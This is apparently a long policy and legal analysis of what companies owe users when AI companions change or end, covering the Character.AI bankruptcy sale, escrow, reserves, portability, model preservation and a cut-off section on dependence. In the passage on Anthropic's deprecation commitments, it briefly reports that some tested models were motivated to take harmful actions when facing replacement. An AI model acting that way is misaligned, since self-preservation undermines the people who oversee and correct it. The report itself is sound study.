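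Vagueness alone isn't a decisive objection. "Reasonable care" was vague for doctors and drivers too, until courts had decided enough cases. But AI companions change faster than case law develops, and a company has to decide today whether to keep a feature. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors also gives some support to the worry about overcorrection. The decision may have been right for minors, but it shows that a company can respond to claims about harm by removing the companion.

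This is a serious problem for users who fear losing a companion. If a company can be liable for the harm a companion does but not for the harm of taking it away, lawyers will usually advise taking it away. Fraser and colleagues see part of the difficulty. They criticise providers for abrupt changes in the past and want restrictions introduced gradually, with adequate notice. An open-ended duty would therefore have to explicitly cover the withdrawal of a companion. Even then, a company would face two vague, conflicting duties and might reasonably ask which takes priority.

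### Which model fits an abrupt ending

The rules on professional withdrawal are the closest model. They let a professional end the relationship, apply whatever the reason for ending it, and specify what the person left behind should get. They also meet ITIF's objection better than a general duty does, because a company can check whether it has given notice, released the records and refunded unearned fees.

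These duties would have made some difference in past cases. Soulmate gave its users about a week's notice, with no export or refund, and would have breached almost all of them. OpenAI would have breached the duty to give notice in August 2025. The 15 days' notice it gave in February 2026 might have been enough for someone moving a writing project, but probably not for someone looking for a therapist. ByteDance would have done fairly well, since it gave Doubao's users three months and somewhere to take their characters. Li and Tang still lost theirs, and the rule could not have ensured otherwise, since it requires reasonable steps and can't guarantee a good substitute.

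Giulia Trojano, a British lawyer, has proposed something stronger, a "right against erasure". Hausfeld's *Rights against erasure* presents it as a form of data portability. Lori Andrews, a law professor who supports the idea, writes in the Miami Herald's *People are turning to AI chatbots for companionship* that the developer would have to either preserve the companion as it is or let the user move its personality to another platform. Her examples include a Japanese man who had married a hologram and came home to an error message after its maker, Gatebox, ended the service. Giving users the material they need to move a companion resembles what a lawyer owes a departing client. Preserving the companion indefinitely has no parallel in any of the professions, and would be a poor remedy if the bond was harming the user.

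The withdrawal rules also fit some losses badly. After a persona change, the company can say that it hasn't withdrawn. A doctor has to explain a new treatment and get the patient's consent to it, but doesn't need consent to adopt a colder manner. Consumer law on altered services handles persona changes better. For general-purpose chatbots, a legislature would have to decide when a provider has taken on anything like a client. Marks's test of marketing, design and actual reliance is a reasonable start, though a company could get around the marketing part by advertising a companion as a productivity tool.

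Enforcement is the other difficulty. A doctor who abandons patients can lose the licence to practise, which matters even to one who can't pay damages. Companion companies have no equivalent licence, and if a company closes because it has run out of money, users may get little from a duty to refund them, refer them elsewhere and keep the servers running for another month.

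## When the company fails: the Character.AI bankruptcy

Keeping a companion running, or closing it slowly, costs money. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A court can order such a company to give users 90 days' notice, but the company can't keep the service running for those 90 days if it can't pay for servers. Fining it would do little good either, because the fine would compete for the same money as its creditors' claims, and some of those creditors are users.

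### Where users rank among the creditors

In an American bankruptcy, lenders whose loans are secured by particular property, such as the company's software, are paid first from that property. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by claims Congress has given priority, including some wages and taxes. Ordinary unsecured creditors then share what remains in proportion to their claims. This group normally includes subscribers who paid for months of service they will never receive.

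Luka owed the Replika subscriber discussed earlier $63.25. If Luka had gone bankrupt and paid unsecured creditors ten cents on the dollar, she would have received $6.33. She might have had a better claim, because the Bankruptcy Code gives priority to a consumer's deposit for services she never received, up to $3,800. But a subscription paid in full may not count as a deposit. In Delaware, where Character.AI filed, one bankruptcy judge held in 2004 that gift certificates counted as deposits, and another held in 2016 that gift cards did not. Someone who used a companion for free has no payment to recover and is usually not a creditor.

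Bankruptcy also weakens any promise that the companion will continue. A bankrupt company may reject a contract, which leaves the customer with an unsecured claim for damages. A buyer can then take the business without most of its old obligations. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces a court notice that proposes a sale "free and clear" of all claims, as far as the law allows. Unless it agreed to, a buyer on those terms would not have to honour an assurance that a character would stay the same.

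A companion platform is worth more with its users than without them, which gives users better protection. Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it looks for a buyer, and creditors have reason to support this as long as a sale seems likely to raise more than closing would. They lose that reason once another month of operation would lose more money than it adds to the sale price.

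### From the filing to the auction

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed under Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). He told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

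The company told users that the service and their subscriptions would continue for the time being, and that it intended to warn subscribers before changing any paid features. *An Update on Character.ai* also explained how to export data or delete an account, and linked to support resources. Users of Soulmate had about a week to prepare and no export option. Character.AI expects to complete its sale around 31 December, 80 days after the filing, so its users have far longer. But the company could tell them only that their companions might end, so they could not know whether to say goodbye. Such uncertainty can leave grief unresolved.

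Disney's opening bid offered them no reassurance. As the "stalking horse", the bidder whose offer others have to beat, Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, but not for the app, the brand or the users' chats. Disney also said it would hire most of the company's staff, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, so anyone who bought the platform would have to run it without many of the people who had kept its characters working.

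A month later, on 14 November, Character.AI named a bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, as a second stalking horse. The LLC had been formed the day before. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Judge Brendan Shannon approved the bid only on condition that the backer be named. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs more than doubled its cash offer. The table combines the company's figures with those in Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

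| Bid | What the bidder would get | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs, opening bid | The platform | $10 million in cash, plus assumed liabilities |
| Smirks and Pangs, winning bid | The platform | $24.7 million in cash, over $32 million in all |
| Immersive Holdings, backup bid | The platform | $22.5 million, plus non-cash consideration |
| Disney, winning bid | A licence to some technology, and some legal claims | $20 million |

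Press reports give different prices for the platform because some leave out the roughly $7 million of the winning bid that isn't cash. The opening bid included a promise to take on some of the company's liabilities, so the winning bid may too. Disney's $20 million is separate from the price of the platform.

Neither sale is final. Judge Shannon has scheduled a hearing on both for 7 and 8 December 2026. If he approves the platform sale but Smirks and Pangs fails to complete it, Immersive Holdings can buy the platform instead.

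### The dispute over a privacy ombudsman

The Bankruptcy Code restricts a company's sale of personal information if its privacy policy on the day it files for bankruptcy forbids sharing that information with outsiders. The company must then either sell in a way that fits the policy or go through a hearing after an independent *consumer privacy ombudsman* has advised the judge. Congress added this rule in 2005, after the bankrupt toy seller Toysmart tried to sell customer records it had promised never to share.

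Character.AI argued that it needed no ombudsman because its policy allowed the transfer, and that it could not afford a long process. An earlier version of the policy did let the company disclose "certain information" in a sale of its assets, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). But the attorneys general who opposed the sale pointed out that the company also told users in the policy that it did not sell personal information, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports. A lawyer can reconcile the two statements by distinguishing the sale of data from the sale of a business that holds data, but few users would have understood that distinction when they confided in a character.

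The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. The office noted that the company had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, while already looking for a buyer. It also quoted a Character.AI chatbot that had told a user it was "a safe, confidential space", as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. A user who asks whether her chats are private is asking a factual question about the company's service, as Moffatt did about Air Canada's fares. She therefore has a stronger case for holding the company to the answer than someone whose romantic character promised never to leave.

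At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not insist on one. By 18 November he had ordered the appointment, and the US Trustee had chosen Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. She must report before any sale goes through. Her role is only advisory, but under the statute her report may cover a sale's costs and benefits for consumers as well as the risks to their privacy. She could therefore tell the judge what users would lose if the platform closed, which nobody else in the case has a clear duty to raise.

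### What the attorneys general asked for

Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale would have to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. They set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract for bidders included none of them. A judge can still write conditions into the order that approves a sale.

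The coalition had grown to 42 members by late November, when it formally objected to the sale. It argued that the buyer should be bound by Character.AI's original privacy commitments. The platform holds chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In some chats, users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The company also keeps IP addresses, along with risk scores for users it has flagged. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the states also feared that a new owner would lift the company's voluntary limits on minors.

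The company answered part of the objection when it announced the auction result. Smirks and Pangs will take over adults' accounts, characters and chat histories so that these can continue without interruption, but will not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer".

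### Keeping the companion or protecting the chats

A buyer can't keep a companion recognisably the same without its user's private conversations. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that Character.AI built its product on conversations that last for weeks or months, and stores every exchange. Deleting that archive before the sale would make adults' privacy much safer, but their companions could no longer draw on past conversations. If the archive goes to the buyer, the companions may survive, but an investment firm that users have never heard of will control their private conversations.

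The plan for adults is much better than selling the chat logs alone, which would have exposed users without preserving anything for them. The Federal Trade Commission set a precedent for this distinction in 2000, when it would let Toysmart sell its records only to a buyer in a related business that took over the whole website and followed the old privacy policy. Smirks and Pangs seems to meet the first part of that test, since it is buying the platform to run it. It says it will maintain Character.AI's privacy standards, but an intention is weaker than a condition in a court order, and a later owner might not share it.

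Asking each user for consent would protect users better than making one choice for all of them. The buyer could keep each history locked until the user next logs in, then explain who now runs the service and offer to carry the history over, export it or delete it. If someone never returned, the buyer would delete the history after, say, a year. Some users who were ill or away would lose their companions, but the buyer would not get the secrets of people who left long ago. However, consent means less when refusing it ends the relationship, because a user who talks to a character for two hours a day may accept almost any terms to keep it.

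The decision on minors puts privacy first, which seems right. These users had already lost open-ended chat in 2025, so they lose less from the exclusion than adults would. But it may affect adults too, because users can create characters and publish them for others to talk to (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). A character that belongs to a teenager's account might count as part of that teenager's data, and an adult who had talked to it for a year could then lose it. An adult the company had wrongly classed as a minor would lose everything. Excluding minors' accounts also doesn't prevent the new owner from admitting minors later, which was one of the states' main worries.

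The states' request about the models is harder to reconcile with continuity. As Jones (2026) explains in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, the states asked Judge Shannon to exclude from the sale both certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built from improperly obtained data, including children's data from Kurbo, a WW International programme. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models.

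The argument has some force, because deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. But if the buyer got adults' histories without the models, the adults' companions would have to run on different models, and many users would experience that as a persona change. A pause would also be expensive. One more month of losses would equal about a third of the cash Smirks and Pangs has offered, and the company might run out of money before the court had its answer.

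### Moxie's open-source release

Embodied, a Californian robotics company, sold Moxie, a $799 robot that talked with children aged about five to ten to help them practise social skills. In December 2024, after an investor pulled out of a funding round, Embodied announced that it would close and that the robots would soon stop working, because their conversation depended on its servers. It could not promise refunds, but it gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children.

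Later that month Embodied announced OpenMoxie, open-source software that would let owners run a replacement server on a home computer. It also sent the robots an update that let them connect to the new server. Owners had to install the update before Embodied's own servers went offline.

OpenMoxie avoided much of the conflict in the Character.AI sale because the robots could keep working without a buyer receiving the children's conversations. But it best suited technically confident parents, who took over Embodied's job of keeping the conversations safe. In its original form, the software also needed an account with OpenAI, whose model supplied the replies. Owners who had depended on Embodied, which failed, now depended on a healthier company that retires its models. The child kept the same robot, though its character may have changed slightly.

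Character.AI could not easily do the same. A company in Chapter 11 has to get as much as it reasonably can for its creditors, and its models are among the things Smirks and Pangs is paying for. Giving them away would benefit users at the creditors' expense. A general release would also let anyone run the characters without age checks or crisis messages, which would be unlikely to satisfy the 42 attorneys general. Open release works best for a small product whose software has little resale value, especially if the owners already have the hardware.

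### Escrow

An insolvent company can't freely give its assets away, so any arrangement for users has to be made before insolvency. In software escrow, a company deposits its code with a third party, which releases the code to customers if the company stops supporting it. Businesses often demand escrow from small suppliers.

For an AI companion, the deposit would have to contain the model's weights, the system instructions, the filters, the memory system and directions for running them together. Companion apps that rent their model from another company could not deposit the weights. The app's developer would also have to update the deposit regularly, or users would get back an outdated version of the character.

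American courts often refuse to enforce clauses that take away a company's property *because* it has gone bankrupt, so the agreement should release the deposit when the company stops providing the service for any reason. The Bankruptcy Code gives some protection to businesses that hold a licence to a bankrupt company's technology. But companion users mostly have a right to use a service, which probably doesn't qualify, so a non-profit or a users' association might have to hold the licence for them.

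Escrow also doesn't cover the cost of the electricity needed to run the model. Someone has to run it for people who can't do so themselves, and take responsibility when a user in crisis writes to it. Escrow could help the users of a small app whose model fits on a home computer, but for a platform of Character.AI's size, a deposited model would be of little use without an organisation able to operate it.

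### Wind-down reserves

A reserve covers the cost of running the service for a fixed period after the company fails. The company sets the money aside while it is financially healthy. It must put the money in a trust or with an independent guarantor, because creditors can reach money in its ordinary bank account.

Character.AI's losses give a rough idea of how large the reserve would need to be. Over three months they total $24 million to $27 million, about as much as Smirks and Pangs is offering in cash for the entire platform. That is $2.00 to $2.25 for each of the service's 12 million monthly users. The true figure could be lower, because a company that is closing can stop developing new models and advertising for new users. It could also be higher, because subscribers may cancel once they know the service is closing. Either way, a company could build up the reserve over a few years but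 could not raise it in the month it was needed.

A reserve requirement would be hardest on small companies, which tend to have the least cash. Some would never launch, leaving users with fewer companions to choose from. Legislators could reduce the burden by setting the reserve per active user and requiring it only of companies above a certain size, though small services such as Soulmate also close. A shorter notice period would also cost less. Thirty days of basic text chat, with exports and no new subscriptions, would give users most of the benefit of a notice period.

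### Insurance

Travel companies in Europe already have to protect customers against the company's insolvency. In Britain, companies that sell package holidays pay £2.50 per traveller into a common fund. When the tour operator Thomas Cook collapsed in 2019, the fund covered refunds for holidays not yet taken and part of the cost of bringing home customers who were abroad. Insurance for companion users could similarly cover refunds and a few weeks of service. It could not sensibly cover grief, for the same reasons that courts are reluctant to award damages for distress.

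Private insurers would charge the most to companies that are most likely to fail, or refuse to cover them. These would include companies facing many lawsuits over harm to children, as Character.AI was. If the law required insurance to sell companions, an insurer's refusal could stop a struggling company from taking on new users, which might be good. But it could also cause the company to close, when the insurance was meant to soften the effects of closure. A common fund avoids refusals but makes careful companies pay for reckless ones.

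Subscribers who pay by card already have some protection, because they can often dispute a charge for a service they didn't receive. But this works much better for last month's fee than for a lifetime plan bought three years ago. For lifetime plans, the law could require the company to hold the money in trust and draw it down gradually. If Replika drew down its $299.99 lifetime plan over five years, it would receive $5 a month, and a user whose companion disappeared after one year would get $240 back without waiting alongside other creditors. Companies would dislike the rule because they often sell lifetime plans to raise cash quickly. But customers of companies that urgently need cash most need the protection, because those companies are more likely to fail.

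## Restoring, transferring or ending a companion well

Money held in trust can repay a subscriber after a company fails, but most people who protest at losing a companion want the companion itself. A company could bring it back, help users take it elsewhere or at least end it with more care. Some writers think users own part of what they built, and so have a legal claim to more than a careful ending.

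### Whether users own part of the companion

In *Your Model Update Is an Eviction Notice* (2026), L. Y. Zhang argues that someone who talks to a companion for long enough acquires an interest in it that existing property law can protect. Zhang divides this interest into three layers. The first is the user's copyright in text she wrote, such as a character description. The second is her stored conversations, which the company holds for her as a warehouse holds a customer's goods, an arrangement lawyers call bailment. The third, the "relational estate", is the way the companion has adapted to her, including its tone and what it remembers, and isn't contained in any single file.

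Zhang compares the third layer to improvements a tenant makes to a rented flat. In the chapter *The Default Parasocial Estate*, each session counts as one period of a tenancy that renews whenever the user returns. An update that changes the companion's personality is then like a landlord removing the heating in winter. The tenant still has the flat but can't live in it as before, which courts call constructive eviction.

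Zhang also wants courts to impose a constructive trust, which would make the company hold the companion's personality partly for the user's benefit. According to *The Constructive Trust*, the trust would apply if a company deliberately cultivated attachment, profited from it, and then destroyed the conditions for it without notice or remedy.

Z. Luo and a co-author credited as Chen Ying Claude make a related claim in *Deprecation as Dispossession* (2026). According to Wu's summary, ending a model dispossesses users by disrupting their relationships and habits, and existing law and ethics don't adequately address the loss. Zhang is more optimistic and thinks no new legislation is necessary.

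The first two layers are less settled in law than Zhang assumes. Copyright lets an author stop others from copying her text, but it generally doesn't oblige anyone to keep a copy. Bailment traditionally requires a thing that someone can physically possess, and in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) the English Court of Appeal held that nobody can possess an electronic database in that sense. A 2025 British act made it easier for courts to treat digital things as property, but left them to decide which things qualify.

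A deeper problem for the relational estate is that an owner can normally exclude other people, whereas ChatGPT's users all share the same models. Zhang replies that the model is like a block of flats, and each user's memories and settings are their own flat. But when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it left users' chats and saved memories in place and withdrew the shared model. The protester who wrote that their companion was "not Rui" without GPT-4o had lost that model, which belonged to no individual user.

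Zhang's precedents are also weaker than they look. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court refused to send a dispute over virtual land to arbitration but never decided that Bragg owned the land. In *Westdeutsche v Islington* (1996), Zhang's main English authority on constructive trusts, the House of Lords declined to find a trust.

Even if the tenancy argument succeeded completely, it would give users little. A landlord can end a periodic tenancy by giving notice, and at common law the notice usually has to be as long as one period, or half a year for a yearly tenancy. If the period is a single session, Luka owed Replika's users only one session's notice. Zhang's answer to the objection that users knew models change also supports only a right to notice, since a tenant who improves a flat knowing that the lease may end still has that right. The rules for doctors and lawyers who withdraw already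 provide a better version of the duty to give notice.

Owning their chats would give users more protection if a companion service went bankrupt, because creditors generally can't take what a company holds in trust for someone else. Users might then have a say in who receives their chats, though nobody would have to pay to keep the servers running.

*The Land Registry Model* proposes a register that makes users' interests visible before an update. A user's interest would grow with use and may weaken after about 90 days of inactivity, but she would recover it if she returned and met the threshold again. Companies would have to grade their users' involvement, and the register would penalise someone who took three months away from a companion for her own good.

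*Worthy of Preservation* (2026) offers a simpler foundation that doesn't require anyone to own a personality. It argues that systems which invite people to rely on them and return owe those people visible notice of replacement and usable tools for restoring and moving what they built. The paper says expressly that these duties are owed to users and not to the AI.

### Bringing back an old model

Keeping a model costs little, but keeping it available can cost a great deal. Take a hypothetical model with 200 billion weights, each of which takes up two bytes. The file is 400 gigabytes, and at 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, storing it costs $9.20 a month. To answer users at any hour, the company also needs to keep the model loaded on powerful chips. If it needs eight, at $2.50 an hour each, the monthly bill is:

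8 × $2.50 × 730 hours = $14,600

That is $14.60 each if 1,000 subscribers share it, which is less than Replika's monthly price, but $292 each if only 50 do. These figures leave out the staff who maintain the filters and deal with emergencies, as well as what the company could have earned by using the chips for something else. According to Kovrr's *Model Deprecation Runs on the Provider's Calendar* (2026), a blog post for business customers, providers time retirements mainly to free computing capacity for newer models. A popular old model could therefore cover its costs and still be retired first when chips are scarce.

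Anthropic has promised to keep its old models, though mostly in storage. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges that retiring a model has costs even when its successor is clearly better. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, the promise lasts for the company's lifetime, so it would lapse if the company failed, when users would most need it.

Only one of Anthropic's three purposes concerns users, and that is to prepare for a future in which models are more closely involved in their lives. The second is safety, because in tests some Claude models were motivated to take harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The third is precaution, in case models have welfare that matters. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were generally neutral about its retirement but included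 a request for more support for users attached to particular models.

Someone who misses a companion is helped by access to it, not by the storage of its weights. Anthropic has kept the retired Claude Opus 3 available to all paying subscribers of its chatbot, but has declined to promise the same for every future model. Anthropic remains uncertain whether its models have moral status, and it made this decision partly out of concern for the AI, though users benefit too. A legislator who wanted to protect users could require continued access for a time without sharing that concern, and would have no reason to require storage alone.

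Historians and scientists also have reason to want old models kept. Johnson and Obradovich (2024), in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, call for ways to preserve them for research while respecting developers' reasonable interest in restricting access. Under such an arrangement, researchers could study GPT-4o for decades while the people who relied on it as a companion still couldn't talk to it.

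### Moving the companion to another model

Data-portability laws let users move some of their data to another companion service. Article 20 of the GDPR covers only the personal data a user provided to a company, and only if the company processes it by computer on the basis of her consent or a contract. She can obtain that data in a common machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, have the company send it directly to a competitor. California's privacy law gives residents a similar right to a portable copy.

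European regulators read "provided" in Article 20 of the GDPR to include data that a service observes as someone uses it, but not what the company infers from that data. A user's own messages clearly count. It is less clear whether the companion's replies do, so a company that read Article 20 narrowly could transfer the user's messages to a competitor without the replies. Notes that the memory system wrote about the user, such as a line saying that her sister's calls upset her, probably fall outside Article 20. She can request those notes under the separate right to a copy of her personal data, but that right doesn't include a direct transfer.

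Portability has a purpose beyond relieving grief. Wu cites research finding that people who can't take their data with them are locked in and have less bargaining power when a service raises its prices or gets worse. But even a perfect export leaves a companion user partly locked in, because of how language models work.

A language model's weights determine how likely it is to choose each possible next word, given the text in front of it. Moving a chat log gives the new model the old companion's text but not its weights, so the two can reply differently to the same conversation. For the user whose sister's calls leave her feeling useless, the log contains examples of how the old companion comforted her, which the new model may imitate well. But if she writes one night that her sister has died, the log has no example to follow, so whether the reply is long or short, tender or practical, depends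 on the new model's own tendencies.

A chat log may also be too long for a new service to feed into every conversation. If the 35,000 messages that Chen exchanged with her chatbot averaged 40 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models process), the log would come to about 1.4 million tokens. The new service would have to select extracts, and its selection will differ from the old service's. It also applies its own instructions and filters. A technically skilled user can train an open model on the log, which does change the model's weights, but the log can't show how the old chatbot would have responded on subjects the two of them never discussed.

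Some users are content with an approximation. One person quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* "partially" reincarnated a companion on Google's Gemini. But another, who had a whole AI family in GPT-4o, realised that the GPT-5 versions would have all the old memories without being the beings who had shared them. ByteDance's offer to move Doubao's characters to another app disappointed users such as Tang for much the same reason. A company that offers a transfer should therefore not advertise the transferred companion as the same one.

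Users can match a new model more closely to the old one if both are available at once. Anthropic advises people to try newer models as soon as it announces a retirement, compare them side by side on the conversations that matter most, and let the new model search past chats. A user can then correct the new model while she still has the old one to compare it with, so a period of overlap is more useful than an export that arrives on the last day. Huiqian Lai, who wrote *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, also favours optional access to old models or ways to carry parts of a relationship forward, The Decoder reports.

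An exported file that lets a user rebuild her companion would also let a thief rebuild it. Knox and colleagues imagine criminals who copy someone's companion and threaten to torture the copy unless she pays. That scenario is speculative, but an abusive former partner who obtained two years of her confidences could do plenty of harm without rebuilding the companion. The company should at least verify the identity of anyone who requests an export.

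### What the MIT study found about endings

If restoration is too expensive and a transfer is only approximate, many companions will end. The most detailed research on how people experience this is *"Death" of a Chatbot*, by three researchers at the MIT Media Lab. In January 2026 they collected posts from five Reddit communities and, after removing deleted and empty ones, had 307,717. About 84% of these came from the Character.AI community.

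A language model, GPT-5 mini, then picked out 86,551 posts that might be about a companion changing or ending. In a test on 500 posts, it found 41 of the 50 that the two lead researchers had identified as relevant, and wrongly flagged another 27. False positives did little harm because the researchers checked the model's selections by hand. They read about 800 posts closely, and stopped when two successive rounds added nothing new. The conclusions rest on those posts, and describe patterns without measuring how common they are.

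Users responded differently depending on what they thought had caused the change. Those who blamed the platform tended to think the companion was intact but trapped behind a safety filter, and kept trying to rescue it. Users rarely tried to repair the companion if they thought it had itself changed. One user repeatedly fed old conversations and letters into a new chatbot, knowing that it would "glitch, and die again", and described the cycle as an addiction. People who saw the loss as final more often reflected on the relationship and moved on.

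Endings that users chose were less common in the posts, and they seemed to bring more closure even when they hurt. One user made strict rules against sending a last message or looking for a replacement, and stressed that it was important not to face the ending alone. Another had realised with a companion's help that they were transgender, and left to live openly among other people.

The study doesn't establish that companies should make every loss final. People who ask a forum for help usually think something can still be fixed, and people who choose to leave were probably more ready to leave from the start. A user whose repair worked may have stopped posting. The data also cover each person at only one moment, so they can't show whether a final ending would have freed the user who was caught in the cycle.

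From these patterns and from research on grief, the researchers derived four design principles:

- *Closure, not ambiguous loss.* The company makes an ending explicit, and users can begin one themselves.
- *Restoration, not rumination.* The app leaves room for mourning but also turns the user's attention to the rest of life. "Restoration" here means rebuilding the user's life, not bringing back the companion.
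- *Practice, not artificial intimacy.* The app presents role-play as rehearsal for human relationships, with a clear label and a visible exit.
- *Relatedness, not dependency.* The app encourages users to contact people they know.

Mock-ups show how an app might apply them. The companion appears as a cloud, which people expect to drift away. After the user has made progress with real friendships, it suggests ending the relationship and reviews what the user has learned. Nobody has yet tested whether the designs work. The suggestion could easily feel like rejection, which may have been much of what hurt Replika's users in 2023.

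The last two principles would also change the product long before a companion ends, and an adult who simply enjoys role-play might resent being trained for something else. The researchers accept that some people turn to companions because human relationships feel out of reach, and that these people may have no one else to turn to afterwards. Closure is the easiest of the four principles to make a legal duty, because a regulator can check whether a company gave a date, explained what would change and said whether the change was permanent.

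Designers have tried gentler endings before. Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died if their owners neglected them, and some children were distraught. In a later version, an adult pet that had been well cared for could find a partner and leave instead of dying. Knox and colleagues suggest that AI companions could likewise reach the end of a story or gradually become more independent of their users. Companies that charge monthly have little reason to build such endings unless they are required to.

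### The empathic shutdown problem

Ending a companion is also difficult because people feel for it. Knox and colleagues named this obstacle the *empathic shutdown problem* in 2025. They ask whether people who care about a companion would be willing to switch it off, even if they believed it was dangerous, whereas AI safety researchers have long asked whether an AI system would let people switch it off.

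There is some evidence that concern for a machine can make people reluctant to turn it off. In a 2018 experiment that the paper cites, researchers programmed a small humanoid robot to object fearfully when some participants went to turn it off. Those participants left it on more often than others did, and many gave compassion as a reason. The paper also reproduces a post by a Replika user who stopped chatting for a day after realising that the companion depended on their visits, and who asked how to make sure it could go on without them. A user in that position would find it hard to exercise a right to delete the companion.

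Knox and colleagues recommend that AI companions by default avoid expressing fear or suffering, and that they offer reassurances such as "I don't experience distress when offline." The first recommendation is sound, but the second would have a company take a position on a question philosophers still dispute. A companion that simply accepts a goodbye would spare the user just as much guilt.

The problem also affects any right to restoration. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of the first protest. A company that withdrew a model because it endangered people would face the same pressure from users who loved it, and a legal right to the old version would let them sue as well as protest. Such a right needs an exception for dangerous models, and someone outside the company needs to be able to check that the danger is real.

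### When the option to return helps

Restoration worked, at least until the model's final retirement, for the *My Boyfriend is AI* member who called the day GPT-4o came back one of the best of her life. Another user kept rebuilding a companion only to lose it again, and most of that user's trouble came from hoping to restore it. In the Replika experiment, an offer of return only partly reduced the mourning people expected, which is consistent with both cases.

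However, the first person got the actual model back from the company that ran it, while the second was trying to repair a companion without the company's help and kept failing. Uncertainty about whether a companion can return, rather than the return itself, may therefore prolong grief. If so, a quick and honest restoration could end a user's search for the companion, while a vague announcement would prolong it. No study has separated the effects of uncertainty from those of restoration, and it would be worth doing so before a legislature bases a law on either.

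Losing a companion is harder for users when the company says it has kept the model's weights but won't run the model, because they have a reason to go on waiting, perhaps for years. The company could reduce the harm by saying at the outset whether it plans to reopen access. If it restores a model for a limited time, it should publish the end date on the day it restores access.

Users could choose their own last day within that time. This would give them a little of the control that seems to help people who leave by choice, although nobody has tested this idea. One user might spend the whole period moving a story to another model. Another might say goodbye and permanently delete the companion in the first week, and the company should then leave that person alone, even if it later brings the model back.

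## Whether protection would deepen dependence

A user who can choose her last day with a companion can also keep putting it off. If the law guarantees that a companion will still be available next year, some people may build more of their lives around it. This would be what economists call moral hazard, where people insured against a loss take less care to avoid it. A law meant to soften the loss of a companion could then leave more people heavily dependent on one.

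### Four causal claims

The worry combines four claims:

1. Legal protection signals that the bond is safe to build on, so users invest more in it.
2. Companies advertise the continuity that the law makes them provide.
3. Users who would otherwise have left stay longer.
4. Companies find it harder to change a companion that is harming people.

The first three describe a harm only if a longer or deeper bond is bad for the user. The bond was probably bad for Chen, whose chatbot kept her attached to a former boyfriend. But Li credits her companion with pulling her out of self-doubt, so another year with it might not have harmed her.

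The first claim also holds only if users know about the protection. Few people would look up a statute on app closures before they start chatting. But companies could tell them, which makes the second claim important. Sesame already promotes its conversational AI as an "ever-present brilliant friend", as Public Citizen notes, even without a legal guarantee to cite. British travel companies display the logo of their insolvency scheme to reassure customers, and an AI companion company could advertise a guarantee of continuity in the same way.

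The third claim is that protection could keep people in a bond they would struggle to leave on their own, because an unwelcome update sometimes pushes them out of it. Butterworth got to know another grieving user because Lily Rose had turned cold, and a law that prevented the change would have removed that push.

### Average effects

AI companions seem to help in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube. The benefit held over a week and seemed to come mainly from feeling heard, though people underestimated it beforehand. A week is too short to show whether users become dependent.

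*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes.

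The randomized comparisons gave little evidence that intimate conversation causes dependence. People assigned to the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed. Those assigned to discuss personal topics were a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent. These comparisons control for time spent chatting, which is a weakness because the engaging voice led people to chat longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text). If an engaging voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, controlling for time would partly hide the effect.

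*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a later trial that varied the AI's warmth directly. Researchers altered the internal activity of an open model to make five versions, ranging in manner from cold and formal to eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, and any numbers in it are on 100-point scales.

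| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it | +7.4 |
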